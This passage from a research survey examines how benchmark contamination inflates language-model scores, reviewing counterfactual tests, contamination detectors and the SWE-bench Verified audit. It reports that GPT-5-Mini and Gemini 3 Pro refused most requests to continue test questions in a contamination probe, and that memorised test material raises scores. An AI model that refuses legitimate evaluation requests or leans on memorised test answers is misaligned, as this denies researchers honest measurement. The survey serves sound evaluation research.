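Lewis and Mitchell (2024) later ran a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and compared GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 263 people recruited online. On simple problems, people remained accurate with the new alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell sharply even though they had usually passed a check that asked for the letter before or after a given one. On harder problems,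 both people and models did poorly even with the ordinary alphabet, so the difference was smaller.

Lewis and Mitchell also tested number puzzles arranged in a grid with one entry missing. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to people or models. But when the missing entry was not always in the bottom right corner, the models did much worse and people did not.

The original researchers, Webb, Holyoak and Lu, replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the new alphabets test something besides analogy. A solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, they argued, and language models are known to be bad at counting. They gave the problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. It mostly used the programs to look up letters' positions, and its accuracy was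 not significantly different from people's. Without programs, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people.

The comprehension check weakens this reply but does not refute it. The models could usually name a letter's neighbor, which is the last step in the example above. But a solver must also recognize that x y l k is a sequence, and in half of the reply's problems the interval is two letters instead of one. That takes several lookups, and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong.

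The two versions of GPT-4 in the reply's experiment also differed in how much they reasoned, not just in their ability to count. The version without programs was prompted to give only its answer, while the version with programs usually reasoned at length first, which may explain some of the improvement. The version with programs also answered only 120 problems, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between its performance and people's.

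Webb and colleagues have a good argument that a model that fails with a scrambled alphabet may still be able to see analogies. Their critics also argue well that success with the ordinary alphabet doesn't show that a model can do the same with any ordered list. Both arguments can hold even if the model hadn't memorized the original problems, because it can know the alphabet very well without having seen any letter puzzles. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026), which also uses a scrambled alphabet, describes the general question as still open.

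### Two worlds with different names

Much of that dispute is about whether the altered problems were harder. In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) tried to keep difficulty equal by writing every document twice, once with real names and once with invented ones. Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent and Toronto becomes Metrovale, so the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The program that changes the names also shifts the dates. It uses a language model to write the articles from a database of facts about real people, places and organizations. The set with real names and the set with invented names each have 6,290 documents, linked in the same way.

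The researchers then wrote 1,200 pairs of questions that require several facts. One asks, "Who is the namesake of the city where Ryan Reynolds was born?" The answer is George Vancouver. In the other world the actor is Derek Veylan, born in Metronis, and the answer is Altheon Metronis. The difference between the scores measures the benefit of prior knowledge:

knowledge advantage = score with real names − score with invented names

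Without any documents, the six models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real questions and almost zero on the invented ones. The score measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one. The near-zero score in this no-context control confirms that the models couldn't answer the invented questions from memory.

Letting the models search the documents raised scores in both worlds but did not reliably reduce the advantage. With a single search per question, the advantage was 4.0 points larger than without documents for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 points larger for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models could alternate between searching and reasoning, it was 5.2 points smaller for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 points smaller for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

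In the most informative condition, the researchers removed the search and gave each model ten documents, including all the ones it needed. The models did as well with invented names as with real ones, or better. They could combine unfamiliar facts once they had them, so most of the remaining difference came from finding the documents. The search software, which also relied on a language model, found fewer of the right documents in the invented world. A tester who saw only the scores with search might have concluded that the models reasoned worse about unfamiliar things.

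In another test, models had to get from one article to another, for example from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds, by clicking links in at most 30 steps. When they saw only the links, the advantage of real names was about 30 points for GPT-5-mini and two versions of Kimi K2, and about 20 for the other models. Letting them read the articles reduced this advantage by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but did not remove it.

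The models' written reasoning shows that this advantage came from knowledge they brought to the task. One model chose a link to Ghent on the way to Brussels because Ghent is in Belgium, although no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When GPT-5-mini saw only links, it used such outside names in 48% of its steps. The knowledge advantage shows how much of a score would disappear in a place the model knows nothing about. It is not a measure of contamination, because using outside knowledge is a sensible way to navigate.

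### Rewriting the passages of existing tests

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, repaired existing tests in which a model answers questions about long texts, instead of building a parallel world, which takes a new set of documents. They first removed the texts, and GPT-4o still answered 41% of the questions in HotpotQA, 35% in 2WikiMQA and 27% in MuSiQue.

The control shows that a good part of the score does not depend on reading the text. Fang and colleagues interpret this as leakage from the benchmarks, but HotpotQA is based on Wikipedia, so a model can know many of the answers without having seen the questions.

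To repair a question, a language model finds the passages that support the answer and writes several versions that contradict it, for instance by replacing Dubai with Mars. The program keeps the version with the highest value of

PPL(question) − PPL(question | rewritten passage)

PPL stands for perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Fang and colleagues describe a high value as a sign that the passage strongly contradicts the model's stored knowledge. But the formula measures how much the passage helps the model predict the question, so it may instead select passages closely related to the question.

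They also tried a simpler method that picks a new answer at random. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA.

| Model | Original passages | Random new answer | Chosen contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 | 49 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71 | 50 | 42 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 43 | 33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54 | 42 | 48 |

Random rewriting accounts for 20 of the 24 points that GPT-4o lost, so the method of choosing contradictions made only a small difference for that model. Some of the loss probably came from removing the benefit of recall, since the models could answer many of the questions without the text. But rewriting can also damage a question, because a changed passage may contradict another part of the text or leave more than one reasonable answer. On MuSiQue, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 23% to 33%, which suggests that the rewriting did more than remove the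 benefit of recall, since that alone should not raise a score.

Counting how often each model gave the old answer would help separate recall from damage, for the reasons given in "What a difference in scores can show". Fang and colleagues made this count in a related experiment, where they changed the question but not the text, so that the old answer should no longer fit. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer to 40% of the changed HotpotQA questions, and DeepSeek-V3 to 13%.

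### New knowledge written by experts

The tests described so far use short rules or simple facts. CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, contains 500 contexts that resemble the material people work with, such as manuals, legal codes and experimental data. To make them, experts altered real material, chose recent and obscure material that models were unlikely to know, or invented material, such as the complete legal system of a fictional country. Each context, with its tasks and grading criteria, took about 20 hours of work.

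There are 1,899 tasks, with an average of 16.6 criteria each. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and a task counted as solved only if the answer met every criterion. When people checked 100 of these gradings, they agreed with more than 90% of them.

Without the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. This shows that the tasks depend on their contexts, but not that all the information in them is new. One criterion requires the production budget of a *Star Wars* film, which a model could know from training. Because grading is all-or-nothing, a model could recall many such facts and still score zero by missing one requirement that appears only in the context.

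With the contexts, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the most of any of the ten models. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the average was 17.2%. Recall can't have raised these scores much, but the low scores don't show why the models failed.

In one task, a user wants a drone to make an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusty wind and asks for a command that skips the safety checks, but the manual in the context contains no such command. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to skip the checks, but its safe alternative plan left out the drone's number, the destination and a required request for airspace clearance. The response met two of the four criteria and got no credit. The model had plainly used some of the manual, and nothing in the failure suggests that it was repeating something from training.

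All the models solved fewer tasks as the input grew, and Claude Opus 4.5's solve rate was over 20 percentage points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55.3% ignored information in the context, 61.5% misapplied it and 35.3% broke a formatting rule. Some answers made more than one of these errors.

### Whether the grading was fair

Experts who write criteria after reading a long document could include preferences that no reader would guess. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) checked for this in a later audit of CL-bench, reported in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. They sorted the criteria into those about content (what an answer states) and those about specifications (local rules on such things as format, order and required checks). For example, a manual may require a log to include the exact phrase "Sequence_Gap_Warning"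 whenever an event number is missing, so an answer that notices the missing number but omits the phrase fails.

Specifications made up 55.4% of the criteria, content made up 22.6%, and the rest were ambiguous. Nearly all the specification criteria (95.5%) followed from something in the context, and only 0.4% clearly did not. For most of the remainder, the excerpt was too short to judge. This is good evidence that the specifications were fair, but it doesn't cover the other 44.6% of the criteria. Most of the specifications (76.7%) were not apparent from the user's request, so a model had to find them in the background material.

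The audit changes what a score on CL-bench means. GPT-5.1 solved 22.6% of the tasks in this study but met 76.0% of the individual criteria. The study's figures suggest that most failures were not near misses, although Zhong and colleagues conclude that they were. GPT-5.1 missed just one criterion on only 281 tasks, about a fifth of its failures. Averaged by task, it met 71.9% of the criteria, which means that its failed answers met about 64% on average. That is a substantial share, but many of these answers still missed several criteria.

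The researchers tried twelve methods that help a model search or reorganize the context, and none raised the score by more than one point. They then had GPT-5.1 list the local rules, draft an answer, check the draft against the list and repair it. This raised its score from 22.6% to 28.1%. When they gave it a list from a different task instead, the score fell below the starting point, so the benefit came from the rules themselves and not just from the extra work.

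In *From Context to Skills*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models prepare notes on each context by setting themselves practice tasks. The notes raised the share of tasks solved from 21.1% to 25.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 18.2% to 21.4% for GPT-5.2. In both studies the models received no information beyond the context, so some of the earlier failures must have come from overlooking or misusing information that was already there. The models tested date from 2025 and early 2026, and their scores are a poor guide to how the much stronger models released since then would do.

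### Rules the model has to discover

A tester can also leave the rule out of the context and provide only evidence from which the model can work it out. About a tenth of the tasks in CL-bench do this, giving the model experimental data, records of observations or a simulated environment in which it has to find a pattern and then apply it. The ten models solved 11.8% of these tasks on average, roughly 6 percentage points less than in the other categories. The contexts were also longer, averaging 16,700 tokens compared with 10,400 overall, which may explain part of the gap.

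In an interactive test, the model gathers the evidence itself. ARC-AGI-3, from a foundation that Chollet co-founded, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. The benchmark compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need, a measure close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills.

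Such games provide evidence about recall that written answers can't. A model that has to discover the rules should waste some early moves, while one that saw the game in training could play well from the first move. A poor result is harder to interpret, because a model can lose by failing to work out the rules, but also by failing to explore, misreading the screen or forgetting what it tried earlier.

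### Lookup and familiar patterns

A model can also do well on some of these tests without much reasoning. To answer that the US fought Taiwan, it only has to copy a name from the passage. CL-bench is harder, but its scores also depend on how much a task resembles looking something up. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks about legal rules and regulations, where the context is like a reference manual and the model has to find and apply the right provision. They did much worse at giving legal advice, which requires them to weigh evidence and decide which principles matter. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower on those tasks. Both kinds of task depend on the context, so researchers can't use the no-context control to distinguish them.

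Invented worlds also keep much of the structure of the real one. In *SynthWorlds*, universities still employ researchers and cities still lie in countries. Gu and colleagues keep this general knowledge on purpose and remove only facts about particular names. Even that is difficult, because an article saying that the element einsteinium is named after a scientist with an invented name would reveal that the scientist is Albert Einstein. The researchers therefore deleted pages with such clues.

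If a fictional legal system has statutes, precedents and appeals, a model that has read a great deal of real law probably already knows how such systems work and needs to learn only the details. Addition in base 9 also uses the method children learn for base 10, adding column by column and carrying. A model that passes these tests can apply familiar methods to new facts and rules, which goes well beyond recalling answers, but passing doesn't show that it could solve a problem for which it knows no method.

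## Detecting exposure from a model's outputs

A model trained on a test question may show signs of it, for example by assigning unusually high probability to the wording or by filling in a part that the tester has hidden. Researchers look for such signs when they can't search the training data, as is usually the case with leading models. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues checked the top ten models on one leaderboard in October 2024 and found that none of the developers had disclosed the training data (*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, 2025).

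Most of these methods test whether a model saw an item, not whether it needed to see it to answer correctly. A model that can solve the robe problem unaided will get it right whether or not it has read the answer. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found signs of contamination in 1% to 47% of the items in six multiple-choice benchmarks. Models were generally much more accurate on the contaminated items in ARC and HellaSwag, but contamination made little difference on MMLU. Even with a perfect detector, a tester would therefore not know how far to correct a score.

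### The order of the questions

A model trained on a benchmark file may have learned which question follows which. If the questions are in random order, a model that has never seen the file would favor that order over others only by chance. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*.

The tester joins all the questions into one long text and adds up the log probabilities that the model gives to its tokens. The tester then shuffles the questions, repeats the calculation many times, and works out

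p = (1 + number of shuffles the model finds more likely than the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles)

If a model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of 99 shuffles, p is 1/100, or 0.01. For an unexposed model, the published order is one of 100 random orders, so it would come first once in 100 tests on average. If four shuffles have a higher probability than the published order, p is 0.05, and if 49 do, p is 0.50, which is no evidence of exposure.

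With 99 shuffles, p can't fall below 0.01, however much of the file the model has memorized. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the questions into about 50 blocks and shuffle within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions from the log probability of the published version, then test whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. This can produce much smaller p-values with far less computation.

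To check the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion weights from scratch and inserted ten test sets into its training data, each between 1 and 100 times. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In another experiment, it became reliable at about four copies. Question order is therefore a fairly sensitive way to detect exposure, at least when the training data includes the file itself.

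Oren and colleagues then examined four public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, on eight benchmarks. Apart from weak signs of exposure on MMLU, the only low p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the easier part of ARC. They warn that this result is borderline given the number of tests they ran. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a multilingual evaluation, used the same method on other benchmarks and flagged every model it tested except the base version of Gemma.

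One possible reason for the difference is that some benchmarks are not in random order. In XQuAD, one of the flagged datasets, several questions in a row can be about the same passage, and even an unexposed model might assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Gemma's base model passed, which counts somewhat against this explanation. To deal with the problem, Oren and colleagues also tested a model trained only on medical literature, which could not have included the benchmarks. They suspect that at least 14 of the 57 files in MMLU are not in random order.

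Unlike most detectors, the test has a known false-alarm rate, but only if the published order of the questions is random. It can also miss many cases of exposure, because a model might have trained on reworded questions, on single questions scattered across web pages, or on a shuffled copy of the file. Such training wouldn't raise the probability the model assigns to the published order. The tester also needs the model's token probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

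### Text with few surprises

Another group of methods, called membership tests, tries to sort individual texts into members, which were in the training data, and non-members, which were not. The best known is Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. Its premise is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words the model did not expect, while a text from the training data contains fewer such surprises. The method ignores the easy tokens and averages only the k% that the model found least likely:

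score = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | all earlier tokens), summed over the least likely k% of tokens

E is the number of tokens in the sum. Shi and colleagues set k to 20, so the score for a ten-token text uses only its two least likely tokens. If the model gave those two tokens probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, the score is (−4.6 − 6.9)/2, or about −5.8. If it gave them 0.2 and 0.1, the score is about −2.0, and the text is more likely to be a member of the training data. The tester still has to choose a cutoff between the two scores.

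Text that is easy to predict can also score high. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that Min-K% Prob tends to classify unseen text made up of common words as training data.

To test the method, Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia articles about events. The members were 394 articles from before 2017, which the models had probably read, and the non-members were 394 articles about events from 2023 onward. Min-K% Prob had an average AUROC of 72%, meaning that it ranked a random member above a random non-member 72% of the time. The best older method, which averages over all the tokens, scored 67%.

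They also continued training LLaMA-7B on 27 million tokens of text in which they had planted 200 questions from each of four benchmarks, and left out another 200 from each. The average AUROC for detecting the planted questions was 86%, but detection depended heavily on how strongly each example had changed the model. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights. When they cut it to a tenth, the AUROC fell from 91% to 64% on BoolQ and from 74% to 56% on TruthfulQA.

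### Old texts and new texts

The WikiMIA result has a serious weakness because the benchmark's members and non-members differ in age as well as in whether the model was trained on them. An article about an event in 2023 is likely to contain names and phrases to which a model from 2022 assigns low probability. A detector can use those to separate the two groups without detecting whether the model was trained on a particular article. Someone could sort many of the articles without a language model, just by looking for recent dates.

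A fairer comparison takes both groups from the same source and period. The Pile, a large public collection of text used to train several open models, allows this because its training and held-out parts have the same mix of material. In their review of 50 papers, Fu and colleagues describe two studies, led by Duan and by Maini, that compared the two parts. Min-K% Prob and several related methods did little better than guessing, as did methods that compare a text with a slightly altered copy or the model with another model. Fu and colleagues found the same in their own experiments with pretraining data.

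They suggest that language models may mostly learn what a kind of text is like, without memorizing each example. A model trained on thousands of news reports will predict a new report in the same style well. This fits the experiments on forgetting, in which a few copies of a question early in a long training run had little lasting effect.

Membership tests can work. In LLaMA-7B, a test distinguished planted questions from unplanted ones with an AUROC of 86%, even though both groups came from the same benchmarks. But the model was trained on the planted questions during a short final stretch of training with a fairly high learning rate. Detection is much harder when a text appeared once among trillions of tokens.

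The problem with dates also affects claims about real models. Shi and colleagues used Min-K% Prob to look for copyrighted books in the training data of a version of GPT-3. They set the cutoff using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorized and 50 first published in 2023. They then examined 100 older books, and for nearly 90 of them the method classified more than half of the excerpts as training data. GPT-3 may well have been trained on those books, but a cutoff that separates famous old books from new ones could also flag old books that it wasn't trained on. A better check would include older books known to be missing from the training data.

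Newer detectors are still tested partly on this kind of data. *Gap-K%* (2026), for example, reports results on WikiMIA and on MIMIR, a set built from the Pile. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (September 2026) compared older methods on texts of four lengths. Min-K% Prob averaged between 56% and 62% on original texts and between 53% and 58% on paraphrased ones. *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024) reports that researchers have mostly validated detectors on traditional benchmarks, not on the harder mathematics and programming tests that developers now use to compare models.

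Sun and colleagues chose the "clean" models for their contamination experiments using Min-K% Prob, the order test, and a third method in which the model has to guess a hidden answer option.

### Guessing a hidden option

Masked-option guessing needs only the model's text output, so testers can use it on closed models. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, take a multiple-choice question, hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to supply it. They hide a wrong option because a capable model could work out the right one. A wrong option could be worded in many ways, so a model that produces the exact missing words has probably seen them.

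ChatGPT filled in 52% of the hidden answer options in MMLU word for word, and GPT-4 filled in 57%. Before testing, the researchers removed questions whose options were closely related, because a model can often guess those. They also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the MMLU test set, after which it got nearly all of the hidden options right. This shows that the method detects heavy exposure, but not how often an unexposed model would succeed. Measuring that would require questions the model can't have seen.

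By contrast, OpenAI estimates in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that about 0.6% of MMLU was in GPT-4's pretraining data. Both findings could be roughly right. MMLU includes questions from professional exams, which may appear elsewhere on the web in a form that a search for matching text misses. Some options are also still guessable after filtering. For example, if the choices are 2, 4, 6 and a blank, most people would write 8.

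In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) compare models' guesses on new and older questions. They generated new questions about machine learning and finance from textbooks and gave the same guessing task to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three models correctly guessed some of the hidden options in the new questions, so the rate for unseen material isn't zero, but they did much better on three older benchmarks.

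This is better evidence of exposure than a high rate alone, but it isn't conclusive, because options in the older benchmarks may follow more regular patterns. The comparison could also understate the difference for two of the models, because Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new questions and Claude Opus 4.6 checked them. A model may find it easier to guess an option it would have written itself.

Testers can also give a model the start of a question and ask for the rest. OpenAI has used a related approach to get models to reproduce code fixes they had memorized. Recent models, however, often refuse such requests. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, includes an experiment that gave models the first 35% of a question. GPT-5-Mini refused to continue more than 94% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro also refused very often. The researchers take the lack of accurate continuations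 as a sign that contamination was not a major factor. But a refusal doesn't show whether a model has memorized a question, so the experiment can't establish whether contamination affected these two models' results.

### An audit of six models

In March 2026, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested six models on MMLU using masked-option guessing and two other checks. It reported signs of memorization on 72.5% of the questions and concluded that contamination is pervasive. The six included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which were no longer the newest models when the study came out.

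For the guessing tasks, the researchers took nine questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 513 in all. The model had to supply a hidden wrong option in one task and a word missing from the question in the other. A question counted as contaminated if the model produced at least half of the option's words or the exact missing word. The table gives each model's success rates in percent and its accuracy on a separate set of about 100 MMLU questions.

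| Model | Wrong option, exact | Wrong option, at least half | Missing word, exact | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 37.6 | 62.1 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.0 | 37.6 | 50.0 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9 | 43.5 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 76.6 | 0.0 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 83.3 |

The 72.5% depends largely on the missing words, which are weak evidence of exposure. The researchers compare the models with a guesser that picks words at random from the whole vocabulary and is right 0.002% of the time, but models don't pick at random. Anyone who knows geometry can complete "the longest side of a right triangle is the ___" without having seen the sentence before. Producing half of an option's words is also easy when the options are similar, and the researchers, unlike Deng and colleagues, did not remove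 questions with similar options.

The strictest measure, which counts exact copies of the wrong option, gives an average of only 14.2%. That may still be a sign of exposure, but the study included no new questions for comparison. The rate also seems to depend heavily on the procedure, since Deng and colleagues got 57% for GPT-4 on a filtered selection from the same benchmark.

Oddly, DeepSeek-R1 never reproduced an option or a missing word exactly, yet it came closest to the hidden options overall. The researchers attribute this to "distributed memorization", in which the model has stored what the questions are about but not their wording. A scoring fault seems more likely, because a capable model should fill in at least one of 513 missing words. If the program compared a long reply with a single word or option, it would never find an exact match but would often find half of the words. A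 similar fault could explain why the model's accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's 58.8% is also surprisingly low, given that OpenAI reported 86.4% on MMLU for the older GPT-4, though the choice of subjects may explain part of the difference.

Another check looked for the questions on the web. The researchers flagged a question if the search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, and 13.8% of the questions met both conditions. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 88%. The study also reports that contamination raised accuracy in science and technical subjects by 5.4 points, but this figure was calculated, not measured, by multiplying the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4 (0.74 ×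 0.181 × 0.4).

For the last check, GPT-4o rewrote the separate set of questions to describe important things instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell 7 points, from 61.5% to 54.5%. Part of that drop may come from extra difficulty, since the model first has to work out what each description refers to. The breakdown by subject also gives different averages for the same experiment, with an original accuracy of 66.0% and a drop of 11.5 points.

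The researchers argue that the three checks support one another because the largest drops, in law and ethics, match high contamination on the web. But they compare the drop in law with contamination in accounting, and the drop in ethics with contamination in philosophy. Contamination was below average in the broader categories. The web search flagged 12.7% of the questions in professional subjects, which include law, and 10.3% in the humanities, which include ethics.

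The web search and the hidden options agree better with each other. Both rank the four broad categories in the same order, with science and technical subjects first. Two random rankings of four categories would match one time in 24. Science questions may also simply have more predictable options, such as numbers in a series. The study gives reason to suspect that the models had seen some of MMLU, but not to believe that they had memorized most of it.

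### Looking for the inflated score

ConStat measures how far a model's benchmark score exceeds the score that models with the same result on a comparison test usually get. It doesn't try to determine what the model saw, because Dekoninck and colleagues redefine contamination as an inflated score that doesn't carry over to similar tests, whatever the cause.

The researchers find this expected score by matching ranks. If a model's score on the comparison test equals the reference models' median, its expected benchmark score is their median on the benchmark. In practice, they fit a smooth curve to the reference models' scores so the estimate doesn't jump from one model to the next.

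The researchers tested ConStat on 61 models that they had fine-tuned on benchmark questions or reworded versions of them. With newly written questions as the comparison test, ConStat detected 98.4% of the models. The best of the other detectors, which included Min-K% Prob, found 70.5%, even though the researchers had tuned its cutoff on questions known to be clean, which a tester normally can't do. ConStat's estimates of how much a model's score was inflated were also close to the actual difference between its scores on questions it had trained on and questions it had not.

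That difference does not measure any gain that spreads to new questions of the same kind, as happened with Olmo 3 on MuSR. To detect such a gain, the tester has to compare the model's score with its score on a different benchmark of the same skill.

Using a different benchmark for comparison can create new problems, though. ConStat estimated that Phi-2's score on GSM8K was inflated by 39 points relative to MathQA, but Dekoninck and colleagues doubt that memorization was the reason. GSM8K lets a model write out its working, while their version of MathQA required it to choose an option immediately, which put a model trained to reason step by step at a disadvantage. When the comparison used new GSM8K-style questions, the clearest case among the reference models was Mistral-7B, whose score was inflated by an estimated 8 points.

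### Reasoning models

Most detectors date from when developers released models soon after pretraining and some fine-tuning. Reasoning models go through more training stages, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, studied whether signs of exposure survive them. They used six difficult benchmarks, including AIME and the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA. They fine-tuned models on ordinary training problems plus half of the benchmark questions, with solutions from a stronger model, and tried ten detectors on them. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on other problems and tried the detectors again.

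The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B in percent. LiRA, the best detector, compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model and assumes the tester has access to similar training data.

| | Fine-tuning only | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, contaminated model | 47.23 | 45.55 |
| Average score, clean model | 38.41 | 40.53 |
| Difference in points | 8.82 | 5.02 |
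| AUROC of LiRA | 89.13 | 80.14 |
| AUROC of Min-K% Prob | 74.96 | 61.27 |

Detection weakened, but much of the inflation remained. Wang and colleagues put the remaining inflation at 7.14 points by comparing the final contaminated model with a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. The fairer comparison, with a clean model that went through the same stages, gives 5.02 points, so part of the effect of contamination had faded too. More of the inflation remained in Llama-3.1-8B, where it fell only from 7.4 to 6.3 points.

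The results behind the averages are also quite noisy. On each year's AIME, the detectors had only 15 members and 15 non-members to compare. LiRA's AUROC on the 2024 questions rose from 82% to 88% after reinforcement learning, although the average over the six benchmarks fell.

Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in the model's confidence. After fine-tuning, the model gave higher probabilities to its answers on questions it had seen than on questions it had not. Reinforcement learning raised its confidence on both and narrowed the difference. They trace this to a feature that many reinforcement-learning methods share, so a developer could weaken the evidence of exposure without meaning to. Forgetting is a poor explanation, because further fine-tuning on clean data didn't have the same effect.

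The stage at which the questions enter training also affects scores. Including the test questions only in a short run of reinforcement learning made no significant difference to Qwen2.5-7B's scores. This suggests that benchmark questions in reinforcement-learning data, like those in Olmo 3's, may inflate scores less than the same questions with worked solutions in fine-tuning data. A longer run could have a larger effect.

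The detectors did worst on models that were already good at reasoning and were trained on test questions in the final stage. Average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points in the four models tested, yet most detectors performed close to chance. LiRA's average AUROC ranged from 52% to 66%.

Training these models on one half of a benchmark raised their confidence on both halves by similar amounts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learned ways of reasoning that also worked on similar questions, instead of memorizing particular solutions. If a detector finds no difference between seen and unseen questions, there may be little verbatim recall, but the benchmark score could still overstate how well the model would do elsewhere.

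Wang and colleagues recommend that developers release earlier training checkpoints of their models, which may still show signs of contamination. None of the ten detectors in their study compares a model's scores on different tests, as ConStat does. This comparison doesn't depend on the model's confidence and might still reveal the inflation, provided the tester chooses a benchmark the gains have not spread to.

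## Contamination found in widely used tests

Most of the best-documented recent cases of contamination were discovered without a statistical detector. OpenAI investigated tasks that a model had solved even though they seemed almost impossible, outsiders read through a published training set, and a software company disclosed that its code was in a model's training data. It was usually easier to show that a model had been exposed to test material than to work out how much the exposure had raised its score.

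### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task comes from a bug report or change request that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already dealt with. The model gets the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. That fix must pass every one of a set of tests that the model can't see. Some of them fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code, while others check that the rest of the software still works.

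In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair. Scores on this subset, called SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. But in February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting them and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision.

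The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the slowdown. It examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require a detail that the task doesn't mention | 35.5% | The fix must contain a function called "get_annotation" |
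| The tests check for things the task doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The task describes one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three |
| Other problems | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to these hard tasks. Flaws should be more common among them than in the whole benchmark, because a flawed test makes a model fail. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500. If the rest are sound, a model that solved all of them and no others would score 83.6%, only slightly above the best score at the time.

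GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which suggested that it had prior information about them. To look for memorized material, OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each reply. All three tested models reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the description for at least some tasks.

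Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected rule for valid usernames in Django, a popular tool for building websites, along with the line numbers of the change. Given an ID and a hint about a missing username, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition from the fix, which also covers a missing password. The hint didn't mention passwords, but a careful programmer might have thought of them anyway.

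Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment and four lines of code that the fix deleted. A model taking the test can already read the old code, so remembering those lines would not help it. The example shows that Opus had memorized part of the project, but not that it knew how to make the fix.

OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks that each model could reproduce, or try the same questions on a model that couldn't have seen the fixes. GPT-5 was also given the correct fix and could have revealed parts of it to the models being tested, although a second model checked for this and people read the strongest examples. The audit is good evidence that all three models had seen some of the material, but much weaker evidence for OpenAI's broader conclusion that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure, because it doesn't estimate how many points exposure added.

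### How a flawed test rewards memory

A programmer who has never seen the original fix has no particular reason to name a function "get_annotation", but a correct solution with any other name fails, while a model that remembers the name passes. Recall helps a strong model little on fair tasks, because it could solve most of them anyway. It can solve almost no tasks with a hidden requirement without recall, so almost every time it remembers the required detail, it passes a task it would otherwise have failed.

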